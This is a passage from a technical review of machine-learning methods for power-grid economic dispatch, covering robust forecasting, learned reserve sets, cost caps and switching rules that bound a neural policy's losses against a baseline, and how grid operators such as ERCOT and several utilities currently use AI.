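Poolla, Hota and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Look-Ahead Economic Dispatch*, measured the trade-off between cost and grid-limit violations on a 39-node test system with three solar farms. The dispatcher had 17 weather forecasts for the next day and aimed to keep within grid limits at least 99% of the time. A schedule that respected the limits under all 17 forecasts still broke them 26% of the time, since the actual sunshine could fall outside the range of the forecasts. The robust method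 also plans for probability distributions within a chosen distance, or radius, of the one given by the forecasts. A larger radius made violations rarer for a small extra cost, but very small radii had almost no effect.

A formula can set the radius, but it assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and Poolla and colleagues point out that renewable output doesn't meet this condition. The formula would also be impractical. Three solar farms over 24 hours give 72 uncertain numbers, so halving the radius in a large sample would take 2^72 times as much data. The researchers instead tried different radii and looked at the results. An operator can do the same with past data, but the radius will then suit the shifts that have already happened.

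### Generating harder data with a diffusion model

D determines which outcomes the method covers. Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form can make past outcomes more or less common but can't add new ones. If the records contain no 600 MW day, the method won't cover one, however large the radius. The Wasserstein distance allows new outcomes, but some may be unrealistic, such as solar output that jumps up and down every hour.

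Wen and Yang address this with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. After training on past data, the network produces new sequences that resemble them. The method then alternates between adjusting the diffusion model to generate sequences on which the forecaster does badly and training the forecaster on those sequences. During the adjustment, a limit ε restricts how poorly the diffusion model may fit the original data.

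The test used hourly carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. This depends partly on wind and solar output but isn't a measure of either. The researchers trained the forecasters on Californian data from 2023 and 2024, then tested them on 14 data sets from earlier Californian years and from Texas, Queensland and Great Britain between 2021 and 2024. The table gives mean squared errors.

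| Training method | Average over test sets | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Robust, Wasserstein distance | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Robust, Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Extra data from a diffusion model, no worst-case search | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Robust, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The diffusion-based robust method cut the average error by 64% and the largest error by 46%. Adding generated data without searching for bad cases is much simpler, and it did about as well as the better of the two standard robust methods.

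Every method did worst on Queensland in 2023, though that test set was not the furthest from the training data. Queensland in 2021 was about 50% further away by Wasserstein distance, yet the diffusion-based method's error there was less than half as large. A radius limits only how far the data may shift, and the error also depends on the direction of the shift.

Wen and Yang found the best average results at ε = 0.015. Smaller values kept the generated data too close to the training data, and larger ones trained the forecaster for irrelevant conditions. They measured only forecast errors, and given the results of Manoharan and of Xu and colleagues, a 64% lower error could reduce dispatch cost a lot or hardly at all.

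### Learning how much reserve to hold

Operators can also prepare for bad cases by holding more reserve. They can decide how much using a prediction set, a range that should contain the actual outcome with a stated frequency, such as 95% of the time. When there are errors in several regions, the set is multidimensional, and the operator holds enough reserve to cover every combination of errors inside it.

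Many differently shaped sets contain 95% of past errors, and some are cheaper to cover than others. If reserve is expensive in the north and cheap in the south, the set can be narrow for northern errors and wide for southern ones. In *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Shen, Chao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the cheapest shape, then scaled the set up or down to reach 95% coverage on separate data.

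The study used a 118-node system with ten zones and limits on transfers between some zones. A statistical model based on patterns in German and US data generated four years of forecast errors for demand, wind and solar output.

| Shape of the set | Cost per hour | Reserve | Coverage in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From past variances and correlations | $100,496 | 1,572 MW | 98.0% |
| From past variances only | $100,473 | 1,563 MW | 98.6% |
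| Learned, one fixed shape | $95,683 | 977 MW | 97.0% |
| Learned, varies with conditions | $97,178 | 1,187 MW | 98.1% |

The fixed learned shape cost 4.8% less than the standard shape and needed 38% less reserve. The version whose shape changes with the weather and time of day saved less, although in principle it could have reproduced the fixed shape.

Including correlations between errors barely changed the cost of the standard method. Manoharan similarly found in a separate test that modelling how errors in different zones move together saved at most 0.64%, even with forecast errors eight times their normal size. The saving that Shen and colleagues found seems to come from putting reserve where it is cheap.

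The learned set also missed slightly more often, in 3.0% of test hours instead of 2.0%. That difference is within the uncertainty of the test, but it could matter because the table counts only the cost of energy and reserve, not of unserved demand. If the difference is real, the learned set has one extra miss in every 100 hours, over which it saves about $481,000 at $4,813 an hour. At Brattle's estimate for Texas, 13.5 MWh of unserved demand would cost the same amount. If the average extra miss left more than that unserved, the learned set would cost more overall. Many misses would leave no demand unserved, because the operator has other reserves and can import power.

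### What 95% coverage guarantees

Shen and colleagues choose the size of their set with conformal calibration, which doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Suppose an operator keeps 99 past hours out of training and scores each by how extreme its forecast error was. The operator makes the set just large enough to contain the errors with the 95 lowest scores. If the next hour is statistically no different from those 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so its error has at least a 95% chance of falling inside the set.

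The argument holds only if the hours are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Hours on a power grid are not exchangeable, because windy hours come in runs, seasons change, and the amount of solar power grows.

A modest increase in the size of forecast errors can more than double the share that fall outside a fixed range. If errors follow a bell curve and grow by 24%, the same percentage by which CAISO expects its wind and solar capacity to grow by 2027, a range that used to miss 5% of them would miss about 11%. The range in the Texas reserve study also missed more real errors than intended, even though the researchers refitted it every month.

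Coverage stayed above its target in the test by Shen and colleagues. But the same statistical model generated all four years of data, so the test could not include a change in the grid that the model didn't already describe.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage over all hours. If 5% of hours are stormy, a set that contains 97.9% of errors in calm hours and only 40% in stormy ones still has 95% coverage overall. The guarantee also doesn't limit how large the errors outside the set can be.

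Yeh's thesis *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations* (2026) deals with part of this by controlling CVaR, the average of the worst losses, instead of the miss rate. In a battery storage test, this kept the CVaR of financial losses at the chosen level. Yeh also trained prediction sets on the cost of the battery's decisions and tested them with and without distribution shift. These sets had similar coverage to sets trained separately from the decision, and they led to lower costs. Either kind of set may still have fallen short of its coverage target after the shift.

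### Changes that nobody included

Every method here requires an assumption about what might change. Xu and colleagues specify a range only for demand, so their robust forecaster has no special protection against a failed plant or a new gas price. Distributionally robust methods need a measure of distance between probability distributions and a radius that limits how large a shift they consider. Conformal calibration needs recent hours that resemble the next one.

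When conditions fall outside that description, losses can be as large as before. The 582 MW schedule in the earlier example works well however common 600 MW days become. On a day that needs 700 MW, it is 118 MW short and costs about $23,600, more than six times its cost on any day the dispatcher had considered. The robust policy for the three-plant grid similarly left some demand unmet when demand rose.

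An operator can plan for a wider range of future conditions, but must then hold more reserve or run more plants on every ordinary day. It can instead leave future conditions unspecified and limit how much more a learned policy may cost than a trusted baseline.

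## How can a learned policy's losses against the baseline be capped?

A dispatcher can limit the losses from a bad network by simulating a trusted rule alongside it, such as the tracking baseline or whatever the operator uses today. A program keeps running totals of the actual cost and the rule's simulated cost, and it overrides the network when the gap gets too large. A program that overrides bad decisions early will also override some good ones.

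### Projection: keeping enough budget to return

A simple cap on the running total cost doesn't work. Suppose the cap is 1.4 times the baseline's cost so far, α is 0.2, and net demand rises from 100 to 110 MW and stays there. The tracking baseline ramps immediately at a cost of 10, so the cap is 14. A network that holds the plant at 100 MW incurs a cost of 2 an hour and reaches the cap after seven hours. In the eighth hour, staying at 100 MW adds 2 and moving to 110 MW adds 10, so every possible output breaks the cap.

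In their 2023 study, Li and colleagues avoid this dead end by setting aside, every hour, the cost of returning to the baseline's output. Their program allows an output x in period t only if

C_(t−1) + α|x − y_t| + |x − x_(t−1)| + |x − b_t| ≤ λK_t

Here C_(t−1) is the actual cost up to the previous period, K_t is the baseline's simulated cost up to the current one, and b_t is the baseline's current output. The last term on the left is the reservation for returning. The trust parameter λ is at least 1, and a higher value gives the network more freedom. The program picks the allowed output closest to the network's proposal, a step called projection.

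In the example with λ = 1.4, holding output steady in the first hour costs 2, and adding the reservation of 10 gives 12. Holding again in the second hour raises the total to 4 + 10 = 14, which equals the cap. In the third hour, any output below 110 MW would add a mismatch cost and exceed the cap, so the plant must move all the way to 110 MW. Its total cost is 14, compared with the baseline's 10.

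The proof shows that there is always at least one allowed output, namely the baseline's own. Suppose the constraint held in the previous period, so that

C_(t−1) + |x_(t−1) − b_(t−1)| ≤ λK_(t−1)

The constraint holds at the start, when both costs are zero and both outputs are the same. If the plant then moves to b_t, its ramping cost is at most the baseline's ramping cost plus the gap |x_(t−1) − b_(t−1)|, by the triangle inequality. The previous reservation covers that gap. The left side therefore grows by no more than the baseline's cost in this period, while the right side grows by λ times that cost. Since λ is at least 1, the constraint still holds. The reservation is never negative, so the total cost at the end of the day is at most λ times the baseline's.

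The cap is zero on the steady day when every bound failed for the plain network, so the plant can't drift by even one megawatt.

At λ = 1, the plant has to copy the tracking baseline exactly. Holding still in the first hour of the example would need 12, which exceeds the cap of 10, even if the rise is about to end. The network can cost less than the baseline only if the operator accepts the risk that it will cost more.

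Li and colleagues extend the method to costs that depend on several past outputs, such as a penalty for changing the speed of a ramp. The reservation then has to cover several future periods, because earlier departures from the baseline still affect costs after the policy returns to the baseline's output. With this penalty, the tracking baseline's own bound doubles from 2/α to 4/α.

### How the projection performed in autumn

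The September–December test compared a network trained together with the projection and one trained alone, with the projection added afterwards.

| Network's training | λ in use | Normalised average cost | Largest cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the projection | 1.4 | 1.390 | 6.09 |
| With the projection | 1.2 | 1.459 | 5.55 |
| Alone | 1.4 | 1.698 | 6.09 |
| Alone | 1.2 | 1.646 | 5.55 |

At λ = 1.4, the network trained with the projection had a lower average ratio and a lower largest ratio than the plain network, which had averaged 1.45 with a largest ratio above 50. Its average cost was about 9% below the tracking baseline's and 7.5% below the myopic baseline's, but both baselines had lower worst ratios, 5.0 and 4.8.

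The worst ratios barely depend on the training, which suggests that the cap determined them. A calculation that is not in the paper reproduces both ratios. It uses the earlier example of a day when net demand is zero until it jumps to 100 MW in the last hour. The optimum costs 20 and the tracking baseline costs 100, so the cap at λ = 1.4 is 140. If the network proposes far too much power, the projection limits it to 118.2 MW. Ramping then costs 118.2 and the mismatch costs 3.6, and the reservation of 18.2 brings the total to the cap. The actual cost excludes the reservation, so it is 121.8, or 6.09 times the optimum. The same calculation at λ = 1.2 gives 5.55.

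A jump of 1 MW would again give the same ratio, so the corrected policy's worst-case loss may have been trivial.

A more serious problem is that adding the projection to a separately trained network gave it a higher average cost than either baseline, and raising λ from 1.2 to 1.4 increased that cost further. The earlier example shows how this can happen if the network always proposes 100 MW.

| λ | Hours before the plant must move | Cost if the rise lasts 8 hours | Cost if the rise lasts 24 hours |
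|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 24 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| 2.8 | 9 | 16 | 28 |

For an eight-hour rise, the network correctly holds still. But with λ at 1.4 or 2.0, which places only a little trust in the network, the plant pays for waiting and then has to move anyway, so it costs more than if it had followed either the baseline or the network throughout.

A network trained with the projection can learn to move immediately when it won't be able to wait long enough. This training is harder because the projection is an optimisation problem. Li and colleagues had to derive how that problem's solution changes with the network's proposal and with the cost so far, since a proposal at 09:00 affects how much budget is left at 15:00.

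In May–August, when the plain network did worse than the tracking baseline, training with the projection again lowered the network's average cost. That average didn't rise or fall steadily with λ, so an operator couldn't have found the best setting simply by allowing more or less trust.

### Switching between the network and the baseline

Christianson and colleagues leave the network's outputs as they are and choose when to follow them. Their program simulates the network and the baseline separately and works as follows:

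1. It starts by following the network.
2. It changes to the baseline when the network's cost since the last such change has reached 2D/ε and the baseline's total cost is below δ times the network's.
3. It returns to the network when the baseline's total cost reaches δ times the network's.

D is the largest possible cost of moving between the network's output and the baseline's. The operator chooses ε and δ, both above zero, and smaller values mean more trust in the network. At δ = 0.1, the program leaves the network only if the network has so far cost more than ten times as much as the baseline. At δ = 1, it leaves if the network has so far cost more than the baseline.

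The method guarantees two things at once:

cost ≤ (1 + ε + δ) × network's cost

cost ≤ (1 + (1 + ε)/δ) × baseline's cost + (1 + 2/ε)D

The first bound has a short proof. Switching from the network to the baseline and back adds at most 2D in ramping costs. The network must have incurred at least 2D/ε in costs before each switch to the baseline, so these round trips together add at most ε times its total cost. While the program follows the baseline, the baseline's total cost stays below δ times the network's, which accounts for the δ in the bound. The remaining periods add no more than the network's own cost.

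The second bound follows from the program's last return to the network. The baseline's total was then at least δ times the network's, so the network's total was at most 1/δ times the baseline's. Substituting this into the first bound gives the multiple of the baseline's cost. After that return, the network can add up to 2D/ε before the program may leave it again, and a final move can add D.

| ε and δ | Bound relative to the network | Bound relative to the baseline |
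|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 12 times, plus 21D |
| 0.4 | 1.8 times | 4.5 times, plus 6D |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.4 times, plus 3.9D |
| 1.0 | 3 times | 3 times, plus 3D |

The D terms make the second bound weak over a single day. If the two outputs can differ by 100 MW and each megawatt of ramping costs 1, D is 100. On a day when the baseline costs 10, the bound is 330 with both settings at 1.0 and 2,220 with both at 0.1. The projection with λ = 1.4 would cap the cost at 14. Over a year in which the baseline costs 100,000, the D terms add little to the bound.

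In return, the switching method limits the loss relative to the network when the network's advice is good. The projection's proof gives no such limit. At λ = 1.4, a network that correctly holds still through an eight-hour rise costs 16 alone and 24 after the projection.

#### Tests with noise and wind

On the cogeneration plant, the switching method cost 10–15% less than the tracking baseline when forecasts were good. As Christianson and colleagues added noise to the forecasts, the cost of the versions with ε and δ at 0.7 or 1.0 rose smoothly from the network's low level to about the baseline's, and sometimes stayed below it. With both at 0.1 or 0.4, the method stayed with the network too long, and its cost rose along with the network's.

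With wind power added, the version at 1.0 was cheaper on average than both the network and the baseline at every level tested, up to about 400 MW. Switching between the two methods can beat both if each is better at different times. But the guarantee at this setting allows up to three times the network's cost, so the theorem doesn't imply this result, which is evidence only about this plant and these data. The best setting was also clear only after the test.

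In the autumn test by Li and colleagues, an older switching algorithm with a preset threshold did worse than both baselines on both average ratio (1.745) and worst ratio (6.41). They attribute this to abrupt switches made without regard to how well each method was doing. No test here compares the projection directly with the newer switching method.

Rutten and colleagues tested another switching algorithm on a small simulated grid with an 8 MW wind turbine and six 2 MW generators. Starting or stopping a generator cost 8, running it for a 15-minute period cost between 1 and 2, and each megawatt of unmet demand cost 3. The neural network received forecasts of net demand for the next ten periods and had been trained on perfect forecasts.

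Even when the forecasts contained large random noise, the algorithm at its highest-trust setting, δ = 0.01, matched or beat the baseline. But when every forecast was wrong by about 1 MW in the same direction, the same setting cost far more than the baseline. At δ = 0.1, the algorithm did nearly as well as the network with good forecasts and stayed close to the baseline with bad ones. An operator who chose δ using random noise could therefore face high costs from the one-sided errors that a new season can bring. The test was limited, since all 92 four-day cases used the same four days of demand and differed only in the wind.

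### A weighted compromise

In their 2022 data-centre study, Li and colleagues average the network's proposal with the previous output and the current shortage, without capping the cost or switching. Each hour, their program chooses the output that minimises the current cost plus penalties for distance from the current shortage and from the network's proposal. Because all the costs are quadratic, that output is a weighted average. At one of the settings they tested, the weights are about 58% on the previous output, 14% on the current shortage and 29% on the proposal.

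The guarantee depends on the network's error ρ, which is the total squared distance between its outputs and the optimal ones, divided by the optimal cost. With the study's costs and this setting, the compromise has a cost ratio of at most 2.36 + 2.5ρ. The plain network's worst ratio for a given error is at least 1 + 10.5ρ.

| Error ρ | Plain network: worst ratio is at least | Compromise: worst ratio is at most |
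|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 4.86 |
| 10 | 106 | 27.4 |

The conservative baseline guarantees 3.70 whatever the network does. The compromise's guarantee is better than the baseline's if ρ is below about 0.54, and better than the plain network's if ρ is above about 0.17.

The losses have no fixed limit, however, because the weights never change. If the network's proposal is wrong by 1,000 MW, the compromise moves the output by about 290 MW in the wrong direction, and it does so again the next hour. Rutten and colleagues proved that if the cost of a move grows with the square of its size, no method can both improve on the best ordinary guarantee when advice is perfect and keep a finite guarantee when advice is arbitrarily bad. The projection's proof needs the triangle inequality, which fails for such costs because several small moves can cost less than one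 large one.

In the nine-month test, the compromise had a lower average cost than both the plain network and the conservative baseline, and its worst ratio was only slightly above the baseline's. These results again required training the network with the correction in place. Li and colleagues also penalised the network's own errors during training. Without that penalty, the network could have learned to make wild proposals that gave good results only after averaging, which would have made ρ large.

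### The price of using good advice

The standard measures for these methods are consistency, which is the cost ratio when the advice is perfect, and robustness, which is the worst cost ratio over all possible advice. A dispatcher would like both to be close to 1, but improving one eventually worsens the other.

Suppose the network proposes holding still during the rise from 100 to 110 MW. Each extra hour of waiting loses more money if the advice is bad, but moving earlier wastes more if the advice is good.

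For a single plant with any convex operating cost, Rutten and colleagues prove that if a rule's cost is within a factor of 1 + δ of the optimum when its advice is perfect, its worst-case cost is at least 1/(2δ) times the optimum, for δ below one half. A rule that stays within 10% of the optimum on perfect advice therefore has a worst-case ratio of at least 5, and one that stays within 1% has a ratio of at least 50. A rule that ignores advice can guarantee a ratio of 2. Their proposed rule guarantees only 231 at δ = 0.1, so the lowest achievable ratio there may be much higher than 5, or the rule may have room for improvement.

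With several plants, or plants that can only be on or off, the limit is harsher. The worst ratio grows exponentially as δ shrinks, and when δ is below a threshold, no finite guarantee exists. At α = 0.2, the value in the autumn test, even δ = 0.5 is below that threshold, so a rule that stays within 50% of the optimum on perfect advice can be arbitrarily bad on wrong advice.

The switching method of Christianson and colleagues allows any positive ε and δ without contradicting this, because their bound includes a fixed amount, (1 + 2/ε)D. On a day when the optimum costs almost nothing, that amount allows an enormous cost ratio, though the loss in money is still limited. The projection also avoids a contradiction, because it has no performance guarantee for good advice.

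Rutten and colleagues also prove that, in the general problem, a rule must track past costs to gain much from advice without giving up protection. The projection and switching methods track them, while the weighted compromise uses only the previous output.

#### Batteries and energy purchases

*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Rasmussen, 2026) starts from the opposite guarantee. Using a large battery earns money but wears it out, so its owner needs to know how much future revenue each unit of wear will cost. The advice is a forecast of that amount, and the safe alternative estimates it from past revenue and wear.

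The algorithm guarantees revenue of at least 1/(1 + ε) of what following the advice would have earned, or about 91% at ε = 0.1. Within that limit, it stays as close as possible to the safe alternative. Its constraints work much like the projection's reservation. If the algorithm has worn the battery more than the advice would have, it must keep a large enough revenue lead to match what the advice could still earn with the extra battery life. Umenberger and Rasmussen prove that these constraints are necessary, since any algorithm that breaks one could miss the guarantee, depending on future prices.

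The freedom they leave depends on a minimum revenue per unit of wear. If that minimum is zero, the algorithm has to follow the advice almost exactly, however bad it is. The paper gives proofs and one artificial example of the safe method, and leaves tests with real prices to future work.

Large electricity customers have a similar problem when they need a fixed amount of energy by a deadline and pay both a changing price and a charge for their highest use in any period. Buying everything in the cheapest hour creates a costly peak, while spreading purchases out means paying higher prices. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) proves another version of the trade-off. Ignoring constant factors, a buyer without advice can guarantee a ratio of √k, where k is the highest possible price divided by the sum of the lowest price and the smallest possible peak charge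 per unit. To get close to the optimum when advice is perfect, a buyer must accept a worst-case ratio of about k. If k is 25, the guarantee worsens from about 5 to about 25.

The paper also shows why a fixed weighted average can fail. Suppose bad advice recommends buying everything in one hour, and the buyer gives it 30% weight. The largest hourly purchase is then at least 30% of the total, whereas spreading the purchase evenly over 100 hours would make it 1%. Replacing the average with a budget, as in the projection, removes this weakness and matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. In tests on historical prices from four US grid regions, with day-ahead prices as the advice, such algorithms came within about 20% of the optimum on average.

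#### Adjusting the protection to the advice

Most methods fix how much to trust the advice before receiving it. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that this can give up protection unnecessarily. One of its examples is the ski rental problem, in which a skier can rent skis each day or buy them once, without knowing how long the season will last. A plant operator faces much the same choice during a rise, because the plant pays for the mismatch every hour it waits or for the ramp once.

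Suppose renting skis costs 10 a day, buying them costs 100, and the forecast is for three days of skiing. Under an established rule with a trust parameter of 0.2, the skier rents for about 50 days before buying. If the season is long, the skier pays nearly 600, six times the optimum. But after ten days the forecast is clearly wrong, and renting longer can't reduce the cost when the forecast is right. A skier who plans to buy on the tenth day pays at most about twice the optimum, and still pays only 30 if the forecast is correct.

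For each forecast, the paper's general method finds the best result achievable if the forecast is right, subject to a safety limit, and then the strongest protection that still allows that result. The tests covered power management for computers and trading on a stock market volatility index, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to dispatch. The method does not improve the worst overall trade-off, because some forecasts leave no room for improvement.

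### What a cost cap leaves open

A cap relative to the baseline is weak if the baseline's own guarantee is weak. For example, projection with the tracking baseline at α = 0.2 guarantees at most 1.4 × 10 = 14 times the optimum. The proof works for any baseline rule that doesn't need to know the future, so an operator can choose a better one. With the rule that guarantees a ratio of 2 for a single plant, the same λ would give 1.4 × 2 = 2.8.

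The cap also applies to the total cost since the program started, not to each day's cost, so the longer the network has performed well, the more it can lose on its first bad day. Suppose the baseline costs 500 a day and the network 450. After 30 days the totals are 15,000 and 13,500. At λ = 1.4, the policy could then cost up to 8,200 on the next day, more than 16 times the baseline's cost for that day, without breaking the cap.

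The switching method has the same weakness. At δ = 0.1, the network's total would have to exceed 150,000 before the program could stop using it. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by treating every 24-hour case separately. An operator could do the same by resetting the running totals each midnight and starting the simulated baseline from the plant's actual output. The cap would then be 700 for a day when the baseline's total is 500, but the network could no longer use Monday's savings to wait through a long rise on Tuesday.

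These bounds limit blackouts only if the cost formula prices them properly. If net demand rises by 500 MW and stays there, the tracking baseline has a ramping cost of 500, and λ = 1.4 allows the learned policy a further 200 for mismatches. At 0.2 per megawatt-hour, the plant may stay 500 MW short for two hours. If no reserve were left to cover the shortfall, customers would lose 1,000 MWh, worth about $36 million at Brattle's estimate for Texas.

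An operator can prevent this by also refusing any output that leaves a shortage larger than the available reserve. The proof still holds because the tracking baseline's output never leaves a shortage, so it is always allowed. The rule would reduce the network's savings, some of which come from waiting.

The program also needs cost data as it runs. It can measure fuel use quickly, but the extra maintenance from ramping may not appear for months, so it has to estimate that cost. The baseline's cost is always an estimate, because the plant didn't follow the baseline. In the cogeneration tests, neural networks modelled the plant itself. If such a model is wrong under unusual conditions, the estimated cost can stay within the cap while the real cost exceeds it. Christianson and colleagues also assume that a dispatch decision doesn't affect later demand or costs, which is more plausible for one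 plant than for a whole market.

Ramp limits cause a more basic difficulty, which Christianson and colleagues leave to future work. The projection reserves enough to cover the cost of ramping back to the baseline, but it ignores how long the return takes. Suppose a plant can change output by 20 MW an hour, and the baseline has climbed to 200 MW while the network held the plant at 100 MW. The reservation of 100 covers the ramping, but the return takes five hours, and the plant is short by 80, 60, 40 and 20 MW before it catches up. This 200 MWh of mismatch costs another 40, which the reservation does not cover.

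One way to restore the proof is to keep the plant close enough to the baseline that it can always reach the baseline's next output. If the baseline never moves by more than 15 MW an hour and the plant can ramp by 20 MW an hour, the policy must stay within 5 MW of the baseline. This is safe but leaves the policy very little to decide, especially on a plant that needs all its ramping speed to follow the evening rise.

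## What do grid operators need before they rely on such a tool?

Researchers have tested cost caps mainly in simulations. The Texas grid operator ERCOT uses machine learning in daily operation to forecast parts of supply and demand, and treats faster dispatch calculations only as a possible future use. Some power companies have moved closer to learned dispatch and report savings in the millions of dollars, but they have not published results from their worst days alongside those figures.

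### Where is machine learning in use now?

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the operator's current and possible uses.

| Task | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Forecasting how much energy batteries hold | In use |
| Forecasting demand from large customers that can cut their use | In use |
| Finding wrong market prices and the faulty data behind them | In development |
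| Warning staff of weather in which net demand forecasts tend to fail | Possible |
| Forecasting power plant failures | Possible |
| Forecasting how much reserve the grid needs | Possible |
| Speeding up the search for plant outputs that respect grid limits | Possible |

The two tools in use forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. They update every hour. Each averages the results of seven fairly simple models, such as decision trees, and a neural network adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather. The battery forecast matters because a battery that is empty at 18:00 can't help with the evening peak.

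Staff see both forecasts on an internal website, so a person sees any wrong forecast before it can affect a power plant. ERCOT describes no formal procedure for overriding the tools or for replacing them if they fail.

PJM's staff can likewise change the demand forecast by hand after its models run. According to a commentary in Power Magazine, an AI agent in California searches CAISO's data and 30 years of other grid records, then prepares reports on reliability risks. Operators keep control of all critical decisions.

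ERCOT also sees a possible role for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in recommending emergency actions such as load shedding. But it warns in its review that these models lack safety guardrails and don't adapt well to physical principles, and it recommends using them only to support experts. Emergency conditions are also the least likely to resemble the training data.

### What savings do companies report?

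NextEra Energy, which owns the utility Florida Power and Light, has a dispatch tool called Grid Composer. Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* reports that it compares manual dispatch decisions with an AI-optimised alternative. NextEra built the first version in less than 12 weeks. The company said on 2 September 2026 that the resulting dispatch and outage scheduling had saved customers more than $20 million so far that year.

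That $20 million figure is hard to interpret without the total cost of running the plants. Some of the saving comes from better-timed maintenance rather than dispatch. The estimate also depends on what manual dispatch would have cost, which NextEra can only model. And the tool may rely mostly on conventional optimisation, in which case its results are weak evidence about learned policies.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, wants better weather forecasts because a one-degree error can change its power needs by about 100 MW. On the coldest winter day, covering that error can cost up to $100,000 an hour, or $1,000 per MWh. According to Smith (2026), in the Google Cloud article *Resilient, Reliable, Ready*, the utility aims to save up to $3 million a year, which equals the cost of 30 such hours.

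The target depends on a custom version of Google's WeatherNext 2. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 did well on record heat, but they did not test it on record cold, when Santee Cooper's errors cost the most. The custom model also has to represent two artificial lakes large enough to affect the local weather.

Google expects forecasts to improve most at longer lead times. According to Utility Dive, Smith said physics-based forecasts do "a pretty good job" for 24 to 48 hours and then become much less accurate. A better forecast three days ahead could give Santee Cooper time to buy power before a cold spell raises the price. It would help less with an error that appears on the morning of the cold spell.

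None of the September announcements includes a worst-case result. Shortages could quickly cancel either company's savings. Using Brattle's estimate of the cost of unserved demand in Texas, a shortfall of 560 MWh would cost as much as NextEra says it saved in eight months. If Santee Cooper could not buy the missing 100 MW at any price, one hour without it would cost about $3.6 million, more than its savings target for a whole year. These figures are rough because customers in Florida and South Carolina may value reliability differently from Texans.

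### The cost of a failure and the cost of caution

Suppose a dispatch tool saves $50,000 a day but occasionally causes a shortage of 1,000 MWh. At the Texas value, each shortage costs $35.7 million, or 714 days of savings. The tool is worth using only if it causes shortages less often than about once every two years. By the earlier calculation for failure-free tests, an operator would need nearly six years without a shortage to show this with 95% confidence, and the grid would change a great deal in that time.

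Good safeguards greatly shorten the failure-free period that an operator needs to see. If reserve and a quick return to the old procedure limit each shortage to 50 MWh, a failure costs $1.8 million, or 36 days of savings. About 107 days without a failure would then be enough, if they cover every season in which the operator plans to use the tool.

Caution can also waste money and raise emissions. In Google Cloud (2026), Santee Cooper's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, says that when the utility overestimates demand, "we spend money on fuel and operations we don't need". Suppose an operator runs a gas plant at 200 MW for 12 hours in case of a shortage that never comes, and turns down solar farms to make room. If the plant's fuel costs $30 per MWh and it emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, the precaution costs $72,000 and adds 960 tonnes of emissions. Doing this on 100 days a year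 would cost $7.2 million and add 96,000 tonnes.

Established procedures aren't always safe either, and a fair comparison has to count their failures too. Once a year, ERCOT calculates how much reserve it needs, and it acknowledges in its review that the result may at times be too low. Its rule-based method for finding wrong prices has missed some problems for more than six months.

Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Three Ways AI Can Help Deliver More Power at Lower Costs* argues for adopting AI tools, saying they can improve operators' decisions and lower total system costs. The article draws on an event co-hosted by Amazon, which sells AI services. Some of the available savings don't require machine learning. For example, ERCOT used a conventional optimiser when it switched to choosing energy and reserve together.

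Grid operators therefore have the most reason to be cautious where a mistake could cut off customers and staff would have little time to correct it, and much less reason where staff can compare the tool's forecast with an existing one.

### What a control room needs from the tool

Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative reports in *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service* that participants in a meeting of utility organisations wanted trusted data, secure deployment, validation, trained staff and regulators' confidence. The report's partners included Terna, Italy's grid operator. These aims are broad, and a dispatch tool needs more specific ones. The seven below follow from the experiments on learned dispatch and from the problems that operators and regulators describe, not from a single official standard.

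#### Outputs within today's limits

In the power-flow benchmark by Liu and colleagues, neural networks kept following the plant and line limits from their training data after the limits had changed. A separate program should therefore check every proposed dispatch against the current limits. Because of ramp limits, the check also has to cover the next few periods.

ERCOT's calculation of secure plant outputs is so slow that the operator has to limit how many situations it studies in real time. Machine learning might help by quickly picking out the most dangerous situations. Operators should still check the final dispatch with the full calculation, since a fast approximation can miss a problem for the same reason as the policy it is used to check.

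#### A range as well as a single forecast

If Santee Cooper pays $50 for each megawatt-hour it prepares but doesn't need, and $1,000 for each one it lacks, an extra megawatt-hour is worth preparing when the chance of needing it is above about 5%. A single forecast doesn't show whether that chance is 2% or 20%. WeatherNext 2 can produce hundreds of scenarios in under a minute, according to Google Cloud, and the utility can use them to estimate the chance.

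Averaging several models' forecasts can hide the risk. If three of seven models predict that large customers will use 2,000 MW and four predict 3,000 MW, the average is 2,571 MW, which none of them predicts. The operator needs to see the disagreement, because the customers may either keep running or switch off together.

The range also has to be reliable. As the Texas reserve study showed, a range designed to contain 90% of errors may contain fewer. The operator should keep checking how often actual net demand falls above the range and how often it falls below, separately for storms and ordinary days if there are enough of each.

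#### A fallback that is ready to run

A tool may stop working because of a software fault, missing data or a lost connection. ERCOT notes that a data source may need better security and a backup if staff begin to use it for critical decisions. NERC's cybersecurity standards make it difficult to use cloud computing for some grid systems. An operator that depends on a remote service needs a backup on its own computers.

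The obvious fallback is the existing dispatch software, but it must already be running on current data when the tool fails. The operator also needs to know how late it can switch back and still benefit. If a plant needs eight hours to start and net demand will rise at 17:00, staff have to decide whether to switch back by 09:00.

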